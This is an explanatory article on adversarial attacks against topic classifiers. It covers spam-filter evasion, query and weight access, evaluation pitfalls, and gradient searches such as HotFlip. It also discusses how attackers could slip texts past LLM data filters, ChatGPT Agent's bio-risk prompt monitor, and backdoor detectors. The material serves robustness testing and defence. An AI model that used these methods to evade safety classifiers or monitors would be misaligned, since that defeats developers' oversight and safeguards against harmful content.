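# Adversarial attacks on topic classifiers by attackers with query access or a copy of the model

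## Topic classifiers and what an attacker can see of them

A topic classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of several subjects or marks whether it belongs to a single subject. News sites use such models to sort stories, and many automated systems use them to decide what happens to a text next, such as whether a message reaches an inbox or whether a person has to review a post before it appears. Because these labels have consequences, an attacker may want to make the classifier assign a wrong one. An adversarial text is a text altered so that the classifier gets its topic wrong but a reader still gets it right. The target classifier is the one the attacker wants to fool.

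### From text to label

Topic classifiers differ a great deal internally, but they assign labels in much the same way. The model first turns the text into numbers, which in older systems record the words that occur and in neural networks also depend on context. It then uses those numbers to compute a score for each topic. A rule picks the label, usually the topic with the highest score. If the classifier detects only one topic, the rule compares a single score with a threshold.

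A small invented classifier makes the arithmetic visible. It decides whether a headline is business news, and it does so by logistic regression: every word carries a weight, and the model adds the weights of the words in the headline to a fixed starting value, the bias. The bias is −2.0. "Shares" has weight 1.6, "profit" 1.4, "bank" 0.9 and "quarter" 0.5, and every other word counts 0, apart from four substitutes that come in below. For the headline "Bank profit lifts shares in third quarter" the total is

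−2.0 + 0.9 + 1.4 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.4.

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts a total s into a confidence between 0 and 1. For s = 2.4, the confidence is 0.917. The label changes when the confidence drops below 0.5, which happens exactly when the total drops below 0.

A text's margin is the distance between its score and the point at which the label changes. This headline has a margin of 2.4. It is better to measure the margin on the total than on the confidence, because the weights add up on the total, while the logistic function compresses large totals. A headline with twice the margin, 4.8, would have a confidence of 0.992, which looks only slightly safer. With more than two topics, the margin is the difference between the winning topic's score and the runner-up's. For example, a model for AG News, a collection of news items in four topics on which researchers test many of these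 attacks, computes four scores, and the margin is the gap between the highest two.

### Where classifiers act as gates

Among classifiers that decide whether a text gets through, mail filters have been studied the longest. Spam is only loosely a topic, but the classic spam filter works like the invented classifier, adding up word weights and comparing the sum with a threshold. Online platforms also use topic labels in moderation, for instance to hold posts about gambling until a person has read them.

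Developers of large language models also filter at several points. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, distinguishes the curation of training data, the later tuning of the model, and controls at run time. Topic classifiers are used in data curation and in run-time controls. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a data filter for documents related to biological threats. The pipeline checks every document against a list of blocked keywords and sends those with two or more hits to a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small language model. It drops a document if the classifier's score exceeds a preset threshold. The keyword check takes little computation and clears most documents, so the classifier stage used only an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

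The survey *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) sorted the methods for removing harmful content in 55 technical reports and papers into eight strategies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls classifier-based filtering hard to get right for dual-use information, where a developer cares more about what a model does for its users than about its underlying capabilities. Topic labels are too coarse to filter such information well.

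Gates on chat requests work on much shorter texts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reports that ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, monitors prompts in real time, particularly those on sensitive subjects such as biology and chemistry, and that a flagged prompt halts the task and triggers a second review. The two checks need testing together, because a text that fools the first has not necessarily passed the gate, and a text that the first never flags may not reach the second.

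### The attacker's problem

Let f be the target classifier, x the original text and f(x) its label. The attacker looks for a text x′ that is close in meaning to x and for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, state this as the optimisation problem of finding, among all the texts that f labels differently from x, the one most semantically similar to x. The older literature on spam instead assigns a penalty to each change and looks for the x′ with the lowest penalty that gets a different label. An attacker may also aim for a particular wrong topic, such as sport for a business story, though a yes-or-no classifier has only one wrong label to aim for.

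In the invented example the attacker may replace each of the four weighted words by one fixed substitute.

| Word in the headline | Weight | Permitted substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| shares | 1.6 | stock | 0.7 |
| profit | 1.4 | earnings | 0.3 |
| bank | 0.9 | lender | 0.4 |
| quarter | 0.5 | period | 0.2 |

All four substitutes still count towards business, but less strongly than the original words, and the attacker has to lower the total by more than 2.4. Each swap is either made or not, so the headline has 16 versions including the original, few enough to list by hand. Real texts can have far too many versions to list. Maheshwary and colleagues consider up to 50 synonyms for a word. If every word of a 40-word news item had that many, the item would have 51^40 versions, or about 10^68.

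Text is harder to search than images for reasons beyond the size of the search space. An attacker can change the brightness of every pixel in a picture by an amount too small to see, and the gradient (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest) shows which way to change each one. Words have no in-between values, so an attacker can't move a hundredth of the way from "shares" to "stock". The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) names this discreteness as one of the two main difficulties with text. The other is that the altered text has to preserve the meaning of the original, which a single swap can change. For example, a thesaurus offers "district" as a synonym for "quarter", but the swap would change the meaning of a report that a bank's profit lifted its shares in the third quarter. Attackers therefore restrict the permitted swaps in advance, but readers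 still have to judge whether the resulting text keeps its topic.

### What the attacker can see

The method of search depends on how much of the target classifier is in view.

| Access | What the attacker has | In the invented example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's parameters, and so its gradients | The bias and every word weight | White-box |
| Scores | A confidence for each topic, for every text submitted | 0.917 business, 0.083 not business | Soft-label, score-based |
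| Labels only | The chosen topic, for every text submitted | "Business" | Hard-label, decision-based |
| A self-made copy | The weights of a substitute model | Weights that resemble the real ones, with luck | Transfer-based |
| Nothing | General knowledge of the subject and the language | A guess that "profit" matters | Passive attack |

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute its scores, and an attacker who sees the scores can determine the label. An attack that needs only labels therefore also works for attackers who have the scores or weights. A defender who tests only against such attacks learns little about what an attacker with the weights can do.

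A copy does not fit into that order. The attacker trains a substitute model, either on the target classifier's answers to earlier queries (called extraction) or on similar public data with no queries at all. The attacker then uses full access to the substitute's weights to search for a text that fools it, and tries that text on the target. If a text found on one model also fools another, it is said to transfer. An attacker with no access to the target can therefore still run a gradient-based search on the substitute.

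Sources define "white-box" differently. NIST uses it for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and calls an attacker who has the parameters but not the data "gray-box". Maheshwary and colleagues require only the architecture, parameters and gradients. Someone who downloads a published classifier usually meets this second definition, because they can compute the gradients from the architecture and parameters.

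The deployment determines which row of the table applies. Maheshwary and colleagues call the availability of confidence scores unrealistic, which is reasonable for a mail filter that only delivers or blocks messages. It is less reasonable for commercial classification services, since NIST describes query access to cloud-hosted models as returning either labels or confidences. The author of a web page that a training-data filter might discard sees almost nothing, because the filter sends no reply. If the developer publishes the filter, the page's author moves from the bottom row to the top.

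Attackers who can submit texts also have a query budget, which is the number of texts they can submit. In *Query-limited black-box attacks to classifiers*, Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017) note that the attacker pays for each query and risks detection with each one. They studied attackers who see a label and a confidence, and aimed to minimise the number of queries. Their method needed on average around 30% of the queries that random modification needed, and under 10% where the attacker could make only small changes to the input. A query limit that stops random modification may therefore still allow a more efficient attack.

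All of these attacks happen after training and leave the model unchanged. NIST calls them evasion. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns to make errors. Someone poisoning the invented classifier would add business stories labelled "not business" to its training set until the weight of "profit" fell well below 1.4. The classifier might then mislabel an unaltered headline. An evasion attacker would leave the weight at 1.4 and replace "profit" with "earnings" in the headline. The distinction is less clear when the owner keeps retraining a filter on the mail it receives, because disguised messages then become training data.

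### Early history: spam filters, 2004 and 2005

Spam researchers worked through most of these levels of access within two years, starting with an attacker who knows everything. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated filtering as a game between the owner of a classifier and a spammer, who gains when a spam message passes and is penalized for every feature changed on the way from x to x′. Their filter was naive Bayes, which estimates from training mail how strongly each word indicates spam and adds up these contributions, much as the invented classifier adds weights. They call the margin, the distance between this sum and the threshold, gap(x).

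Each possible change lowers the sum by a known amount at a known cost, so the spammer's best move is to make the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap, or to leave the message alone if that set costs more than a delivered message is worth. With arbitrary costs, this contains the knapsack problem, so it is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every large case quickly). Dalvi and colleagues rounded the contributions to whole units, which let them find near-optimal answers by dynamic programming. If every added word costs the same, the spammer need only add the words that lower the sum most first.

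They tested this on Ling-Spam, a corpus from a linguistics mailing list that includes 481 spam messages, and treated blocking a legitimate message as ten times worse than missing a spam. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages before any changes. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. The synonym attack is the closer precursor to attacks on topic classifiers because it roughly preserves the message's content.

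Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipates the spammer's best move. It missed only 93 spam messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. That is an impressive recovery, but it depends on the generous assumption that the filter's owner knows the spammer's costs and the spammer plays the predicted strategy. When they repeated the added-words game for many rounds, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Words that looked innocent in one round appeared in so much spam that they stopped helping the spammer in the next. The spammer then dropped them, and they became useful again.

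Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers rarely have perfect knowledge of a classifier, and studied an attacker who sees only its labels. Their spammer sends messages to a test account behind the filter and observes which ones arrive. The spammer takes one message that passes and one that the filter blocks, and changes one into the other word by word until the label flips. The filter must give weight to the word that flipped it. To disguise a particular spam message, the spammer starts from the message that passes and makes it more like the spam, either by removing one difference between them or by replacing two differences with a single new one, and keeps each change that still gets through. For filters that register only the presence or absence of words, Lowd and Meek proved that the final message requires at most twice the minimum number of changes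 to the spam, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

Their proofs also show precisely how discrete text makes the attack harder. When features vary continuously, changing a single well-chosen feature can bring an attacker as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the filter. But when words are only present or absent, even deciding whether a given word can ever change the label is NP-complete. The attacker gets around this by accepting a good evasion rather than the best one, which doesn't require learning the whole filter.

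In practice the disguises were closer to optimal than the proof guarantees. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other a maximum entropy model (which for two classes is logistic regression, like the invented classifier). They ran the attack with three word lists. More than half the time, the number of changed words was within 17% of the minimum, and it never exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. The median disguise changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the list. The attack needed many queries, with medians from 9,000 to 261,000 per message. These figures exclude the runs that never found a first word to work with, which made up 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for the maximum entropy model.

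*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion study by Lowd and Meek from the same year, shows how much the feedback helps by comparing spammers who could send test messages with spammers who had to guess. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. With lists of common words, it would have taken some 850 to 2,100 additions to get the median blocked message past the filter. Words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam worked better, and fewer than 150 were enough with the right source of ordinary English. But the best source against naive Bayes was the worst against maximum entropy, and vice versa, and a spammer without feedback cannot tell which filter is in use. With test queries, 30 words were enough against either filter.

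Writing from this period uses "poisoning" loosely. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses Lowd and Meek's failed random-word attack alongside cases in which the filter had learned from corrupted mail.

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the query attack from linear filters to classifiers for which one of the two classes occupies a convex region, again without reconstructing the boundary between the classes. According to NIST, two groups independently used gradients in 2013 to fool neural networks and other models whose weights they held. Query counts have also fallen. NIST reports that recent attacks on models with query access typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That figure is not specific to text, so it isn't directly comparable to the thousands of queries that Lowd and Meek needed, but a defender would be unwise to plan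 around the older number.

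## What counts as fooling the classifier, and how to measure it

Query counts and success rates mean little until the tester decides which altered texts count as successes. An attacker who may write anything can get past a business classifier by replacing the business story with a recipe. Before running any attack, the tester therefore needs to list the changes the attacker may make and the checks an altered text must pass.

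In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) proposed four kinds of constraint on an altered text. It should keep the original's meaning, stay close to its wording, add no grammatical errors, and give a reader no reason to suspect tampering. A text can fail on the last constraint alone. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" means much the same as Shakespeare's line, but a reader would suspect that someone had changed it.

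### Permitted changes

Attackers mostly use four kinds of change. The table applies each to the invented classifier's headline, whose total of 2.4 has to drop below 0.

| Change | Headline afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | Bank proift lifts shares in third quarter | 1.0 |
| Synonym swap | Bank earnings lifts shares in third quarter | 1.3 |
| Paraphrase | Shares rise as bank reports profit for third quarter | 2.4 |
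| Added text | Bank profit lifts shares in third quarter, rain due later | 2.4 |

The typo lowers the score more than the synonym does, because "proift" has no weight and the full 1.4 for "profit" is lost, while "earnings" still contributes 0.3. The paraphrase and the added words don't lower the score, because this classifier ignores word order and gives no word a negative weight. Rewording can change a neural classifier's scores, and adding words worked against the spam filters Lowd and Meek studied because some words lowered those filters' totals.

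The kind of change affects which checks make sense. Counting changed words works for word swaps but not for paraphrases, since a faithful paraphrase may share few words with the original. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, point out that paraphrase generators that force a text into a preset sentence pattern can turn a statement into a question. Typos keep the meaning as long as readers can correct them, but readers notice them. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, left typos out of their survey of readers for that reason, and added that spelling and grammar checkers can often undo them.

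### What each check misses

The perturbation rate is the share of words that the attack changed. If the attacker makes all four permitted swaps, the invented headline becomes "Lender earnings lifts stock in third period". Its total is −0.4, so the label changes, and the perturbation rate is 4 out of 7, or 57%. The rate counts every swap equally, even though replacing "bank" with "lender" is harmless while changing the last two words to "third period" suggests ice hockey.

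Substitutes taken from a thesaurus can still change a text's meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 adversarial texts that the PWWS attack produced from AG News. PWWS draws its substitutes from the WordNet dictionary. Of the 26,600 substitutes, only 20% were synonyms for the original word in the sense used in the text. Another 75% were synonyms for some other sense of the word.

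Many attacks filter their word swaps with a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector. They compare the vectors of the original and altered texts by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, and reject the altered text if the similarity is below a threshold. Chiang and Lee tested this check by swapping up to ten words per AG News text. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as true synonyms did. Even random common words mostly left it above 0.80, and attacks often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The similarity reflects how many words have changed much better than it reflects what they mean.

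Comparing the vectors of single words catches antonyms better, if the vectors come from a model trained to keep antonyms apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this check scored 0.98 at telling correct synonyms from antonyms, but only 0.63 at telling correct synonyms from synonyms for the wrong sense of the word.

Grammar checkers miss many wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News texts in which LanguageTool, an open-source checker, had found no errors, and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per text. "Earnings lifts" in the invented headline is this kind of mistake. Strict similarity thresholds worsen the problem by pushing the attack towards wrong verb forms that the grammar check misses, because other forms of the same word score higher than real synonyms.

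Testers usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model such as GPT-2 assigns the words a low probability. A fluent text can still differ in meaning from the original. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate word swaps made by BAE, an attack that uses substitutes a language model predicts from the context. Only 3% of the swaps had an average rating above "somewhat agree" on whether the meaning was preserved.

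The remaining option is to ask human readers, whose answers depend on what they are asked. Morris and colleagues recommend asking whether the change preserves the meaning, because people may call two passages "similar" when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. Hauser and colleagues highlighted each changed word in a window of 11 words so that raters could not skim past it. For a topic classifier, it is more direct to show readers only the altered text and ask for its topic. This test is also more lenient, since a story can lose some of its meaning and still obviously be about business.

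### Why topics are a special case

A news story usually spreads its subject over many words, so an attacker has to change several of them, whereas one adjective can decide whether a film review is favourable. TextFooler, a widely used attack that replaces words with their neighbours in a space of word vectors, changes about 9 of the 38.6 words in an average AG News text, according to Chiang and Lee. Hauser and colleagues measured a replacement rate of 24% on AG News and 16% on Yelp reviews. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that its changes were more perceptible to readers on AG News than on film reviews, and attributes this to the higher replacement rate.

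With so many swaps, the text itself may drift towards another topic. Hauser and colleagues checked which of the four AG News topics used each word most, relative to the topic's size. This was the story's true topic for 67% of the words TextFooler removed but only 25% of the words it inserted, which is about what random words would give with four topics. The new words were also rare, with a median of 18 appearances in the training data against 736 for the words they replaced. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from removing evidence of the topic, and after enough swaps a reader loses that evidence too.

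The topics also overlap. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes a test in which crowd workers assigned topics to AG News stories. They agreed with the official label for only 71% of the unaltered stories, compared with 70% of those altered by TextFooler and 68% of those altered by CLARE, the paper's own attack. Most of the disagreement was therefore there before the attacks, and the paper attributes it to stories that fit both business and science and technology. Before starting an attack, a tester should have readers label the original stories and drop any whose topic they dispute.

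### The dispute over validity

Until 2020, papers on synonym attacks routinely reported success rates above 80%, but some of the successes changed the text's meaning. TextFooler, for example, turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". To test whether the altered texts should count as successes, Morris and colleagues had judges rate whether each change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28, and an attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

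They then looked for the thresholds at which people did agree. This raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute from 0.5 to 0.9, and the minimum similarity between the sentences to 0.98. With these limits and a grammar check, they reran TextFooler's search on BERT, a language model that most of these studies use as the target classifier.

| Data set | Success, original constraints | Success, stricter constraints |
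|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop. Without it, success on Yelp rose back to 74.6%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%. None of the five datasets is about topics, but Hauser and colleagues found a similar drop on AG News. TextFooler as published succeeded on 85% of their texts. It compared each new version of a text with the previous version, so differences from the original could add up over successive swaps. When they changed it to compare each version with the original, success fell to 25%. It fell to 7.5% when they also raised the thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences.

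The same paper also makes the more drastic claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. Raters who saw TextFooler's swaps in context accepted 24% of them. Hauser and colleagues count an altered text as valid only if every swap in it is valid, and they treat the swaps as independent, so a text with three swaps has a 0.24³ chance of being valid, or 1.4%. Averaging over the numbers of swaps the attacks made gives about 4% valid texts for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. This may be a fair estimate for meaning, but it is much too low for topics, because readers can still recognise a story about a bank when one word in forty is a poor synonym.

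Studies that asked readers to label the texts report milder results. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, 378 participants read film and business reviews, some of them altered by one of nine attacks. They gave the correct sentiment for 72% of the altered reviews, against 89% of the unaltered ones. They labelled 86% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which was not significantly worse than the originals, but only 55% of BAE's, which is close to guessing. They also identified 60% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. In *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, 61% to 74% of altered texts kept their label, depending on the attack. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports that volunteers confirmed the official topic for 77% of 200 altered AG News texts, and rated their fluency and grammar at 3.6 out of 5, against 4.1 for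 the originals.

The most recent figures for topics come from *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which compared five attacks, including its own, that use only the classifier's predicted labels. The paper used GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, to classify the altered AG News texts. GPT-4o assigned the original topic to 73% to 87% of them, depending on the attack, compared with 89.4% accuracy on the unaltered stories. By this measure, the highest-scoring attack barely affected the topic. But GPT-4o rated only 10% to 16% of the same texts as fully understandable.

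GPT-4o is an imperfect substitute for a human reader, partly because Guo and colleagues also fooled a GPT-4o model in another part of the paper. They tested human readers only on film reviews. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts per attack, and got 63% to 70% right on single sentences and 64% to 91% right on full reviews. A text can also keep its label but stop making sense. In an example from their appendix, a restaurant review in which "top notch" service had become "top buttocks" fooled a Llama 2 model, though the review still reads as favourable.

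The two camps disagree partly because they set different requirements for a successful attack. If the altered text must preserve the original's meaning and grammar, the success rate falls to a small fraction of the published one. Many altered texts still qualify under the looser requirement of preserving only the topic, even when they read badly.

### When clumsy text is good enough

Which standard applies depends on who reads the text after the classifier. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone distributing illegal PDFs. The people who download them know that the uploader has altered the text and don't mind, as long as they can follow it. Similarly, a gambling promoter who wants to keep a post out of a review queue can use awkward wording as long as customers understand the offer.

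Dyrmishi and colleagues argue the opposite for fake news and phishing, which fail if the reader finds the wording odd. A copied essay meant to get past a plagiarism checker also needs clean grammar, because a teacher will read it. A tester should choose constraints that match the deployment and, if in doubt, run the attack once under strict constraints and once under the loosest ones a real attacker could accept. The loose run matters most where no person sees the text before the label takes effect.

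### Success rate, accuracy under attack and queries

The attack success rate is the number of texts for which the attack finds an adversarial version, divided by the number of correctly classified texts that it tried. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly once the attacker has replaced every text they can. If A is the ordinary accuracy and S the success rate, then

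accuracy under attack = A × (1 − S).

Hauser and colleagues' BERT classifier had an accuracy of 94.57% on AG News, and TextFooler succeeded on 84.99% of the correctly classified texts, so the accuracy under attack was about 0.9457 × 0.1501, or 14%. It is worth reporting both the success rate and the accuracy under attack, because a defence can lower the success rate without improving the classifier. This happens when the defence makes the classifier misfile some borderline stories before any attack, which removes the easiest targets from the calculation. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) warns that the usual practice of attacking a sample of about 1,000 correctly classified texts can bias the result.

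A lower mean query count can result from an attack stopping sooner rather than searching more efficiently. In a separate comparison on film-review sentences, Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's search averaged 77 queries per text under its original constraints and 27 under stricter ones. It stopped sooner because it had fewer permitted substitutes to try, and its success rate fell from 91% to 11%. The genetic algorithm continued searching under the stricter constraints, and its mean rose from 3,226 queries to 4,432.

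The same comparison also found that the genetic attack's search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's under equal constraints, with 95% against 91% under the loose rules and 12% against 11% under the strict ones, but it used more than 40 times as many queries. TextFooler had the higher published success rate, but it had used looser constraints. Two attacks, or two defended classifiers, can only be compared meaningfully if the permitted changes and the checks stay the same.

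The query budget has an equally large effect. When Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on AG News, it succeeded on 16% of texts with a cap of 100 queries, 36% with 200 and 56% with 300. Extra queries can also let attacks that see only labels change fewer words. The label-only attack by Maheshwary and colleagues changed 39% of the words with 100 queries and 29% with 300. Moraffah and Liu found a similar trade-off for paraphrases, where putting more weight on similarity to the original lowered the success rate. So a useful test reports the success rate at several query budgets, under fixed constraints, along with the share of successes that readers still assign to the original topic.

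### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

If the owner changes the classifier and it then correctly labels the adversarial texts that fooled the old version, this shows only that those texts no longer work. A real attacker would search again against the new version, and may well have read about the defence.

Hauser and colleagues' defence has two parts, but they tested it with adversarial texts that TextFooler had found by searching against only the first. That part, training the classifier on texts with randomly swapped words, lowered TextFooler's success on AG News from 85% to 52%. The second part is a vote. The system makes eight copies of each incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each copy (leaving out very common ones) with random near neighbours, and adds up the scores. Adding the vote lowered success to 3.9%. TextFooler stops at the first text that flips the label,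 and such a text tends to lie just past the boundary, where almost any disturbance can push it back. Blanking out a random 5% of the words restored the correct label for 63% of adversarial AG News texts, averaged over three attacks. An attacker who knew about the vote would keep searching until a text survived it. Hauser and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker would face the whole system, and left that test to others. They expected the attack to remain hard, because random changes make it difficult to find which words matter.

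They may be right, but an attack can also fail when adversarial texts exist. Suppose the owner of the invented classifier rounds every confidence to a whole number. The original headline now scores 1 instead of 0.917. The most damaging single swap, "earnings" for "profit", leaves a true confidence of 0.786, which also rounds to 1. An attack that tests one word at a time and ranks the words by how far the confidence drops sees a score of 1 all four times and gives up, with a success rate of zero. But the weights haven't changed, and the headline with all four swaps still has a total of −0.4. An attacker who knows about the rounding would skip the ranking and try combinations of swaps, of which there are only 15.

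A tester can check whether a defence stops adversarial texts from working or only makes them harder to find. If the defence is sound, adversarial texts found on an undefended copy should fail on the defended classifier. An attack that uses the model's weights should do at least as well as one that doesn't, and if it does worse, the defence is probably interfering with the search. If the classifier's output is randomised, the attack should repeat each query and average the answers. If the success rate keeps rising as the attacker is allowed more queries, the defence is mainly increasing the number of queries an attack needs. That may still be useful, but the owner needs to know how many queries it adds.

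Informed attacks also weaken detectors. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) studies a different threat, classifiers that attackers have trained to give a wrong label whenever a hidden trigger appears. One warning sign is a model explanation that doesn't fit the text. This signal weakened when the attackers also trained the model to explain its AG News labels plausibly. A second signal held up better, but attacks still succeeded 46% to 63% of the time with the detector set to flag 10% of clean texts.

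### How much a clean result proves

Say that an informed attack fails on all 300 texts in a test. The true success rate p could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent texts is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If an attack fails on every text in a sample, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3 divided by the number of texts, or about 3% for 100 texts. This bound applies only to the attack tested, with the budget it had, on texts like those in the sample. Attackers who can choose their texts will prefer ones that are already close to another topic.

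Small success rates also add up. If each independent try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

Whether the tries are independent depends on the attacker's aim. A classifier without randomness always gives the same text the same answer, so resubmitting a failed text gains nothing. If 5% of stories are easy to misfile and the rest are impossible, an attacker with one particular story may never succeed. A spammer with 50 unrelated messages, any of which will do, has the full 92% chance. A test on 300 texts that finds no errors cannot rule out a 1% rate, and at that rate the same spammer would still have a 39% chance of getting at least one message through.

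## Searching with the model's weights

An attacker who has the target classifier's weights can run every trial on their own machine. The search uses no query budget, and the owner sees nothing until the finished text arrives. Anyone who downloads a published classifier or obtains a leaked copy can attack it this way. Maheshwary and colleagues say that attackers rarely have such access, but a classifier's owner always has it and can use it for testing.

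*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that such a test gives the owner two bounds. If the classifier is still correct on 20% of the test texts after the attack, its accuracy against the best possible attack is 20% or lower. If the test attack is strong, accuracy should be 20% or higher against less informed attackers who are allowed to make the same changes.

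### The invented headline with known weights

An attacker who can read the invented classifier's weights can plan the attack without querying it. They subtract each substitute's weight from the weight of the word it replaces, then make the swaps with the largest differences first until the total drops below 0.

| Swap | Lowers the total by | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| profit → earnings | 1.1 | 1.3 |
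| shares → stock | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| bank → lender | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| quarter → period | 0.3 | not needed |

The best pair of swaps lowers the total by 2.0, less than the margin of 2.4. The best three lower it by 2.5, so the headline "Lender earnings lifts stock in third quarter" gets a confidence of 0.475 and the label "not business". This is the only set of three that works, since replacing "quarter" instead of "bank" would lower the total by only 2.3. The attacker has not yet sent any queries to the target.

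"Shares" has the largest weight, but replacing "profit" with "earnings" lowers the total more than replacing "shares" with "stock", because "stock" still contributes 0.7 and "earnings" only 0.3. The attacker therefore has to rank swaps by the difference between the two words' weights. Subtracting the weights gives the effect of a swap because each word adds a fixed amount to the total. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so the attacker has to estimate the differences from the gradient.

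### One gradient for every swap

A neural classifier represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that the network can compute with. Let the word a stand at position i, with embedding e_a. Let J be the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct topic a low probability. The gradient g_i records how fast J rises as each number in the embedding at position i increases. If the embedding moves by a small amount d, the loss changes by about d · g_i, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Replacing a with another word b moves the embedding by e_b − e_a, which gives

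change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g_i.

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current text. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) bases an attack on it, mainly for classifiers that read text character by character. The attack represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Changing *a* to *b* adds −1 at *a*'s place and +1 at *b*'s, so the estimated change in loss is the gradient's entry for *b* minus its entry for *a*. For a model with embeddings, this equals the estimate computed from the embeddings, because the 1 only selects which embedding the model uses.

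Scoring word swaps with gradients takes little computation. One forward pass through the model computes the loss, and one backward pass computes the gradients at all positions. Each swap then takes only a dot product to score. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, score all words at all positions with a single matrix multiplication, though they look for swaps that lower the loss rather than raise it, so that a model trained on the text learns little from it. Their AG News texts average 43 words. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a text of that length has about 1.29 million possible single swaps, and testing each one directly would take as many forward passes.

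### From a ranking to a finished text

One swap rarely suffices, so the attacker repeats the procedure:

1. Run the classifier on the current text and compute the gradients.
2. Estimate the effect of every swap and discard those that break the constraints.
3. Run the classifier on the most promising candidates and keep the one with the highest true loss.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise start again from the new text, until the limit on changes runs out.

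This is a greedy search because it commits to the best swap at every round. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts and extends each of them, so a swap that looks second-best now can still lead to the best result later. HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each change and adds up the estimates. For a story of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, a search with a beam of 10 texts and a limit of 20 changes takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Testing every possible change at every step would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

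The attacker can also run one search for many texts. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) averages the gradient over a batch of texts and uses the same estimate to find a short phrase that pushes them all towards a chosen label. Longer phrases work better but are easier to notice.

### HotFlip on news stories

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level neural network from 2017 that misclassified 8.27% of AG News stories without any attack. The attacker could change up to 10% of a story's characters, but each changed word had to fall outside the vocabulary, so "mood" could become "mooP" but not "moon". Using beam search with a width of 10, the attack pushed the classifier to at least 90% confidence in a wrong topic on more than 90% of stories. When a wrong label with 50% confidence counted as a success, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the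 characters. Greedy search did worse, particularly at producing high-confidence errors.

Changing one character was enough to change the classifier's label for some stories. Replacing "mood" with "mooP" moved a report on the Soweto township from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. The alterations had little effect on how well people identified the topic. On 600 stories, half of them altered, crowd workers had a median accuracy of 87.49% for the originals and 85.71% for the altered versions.

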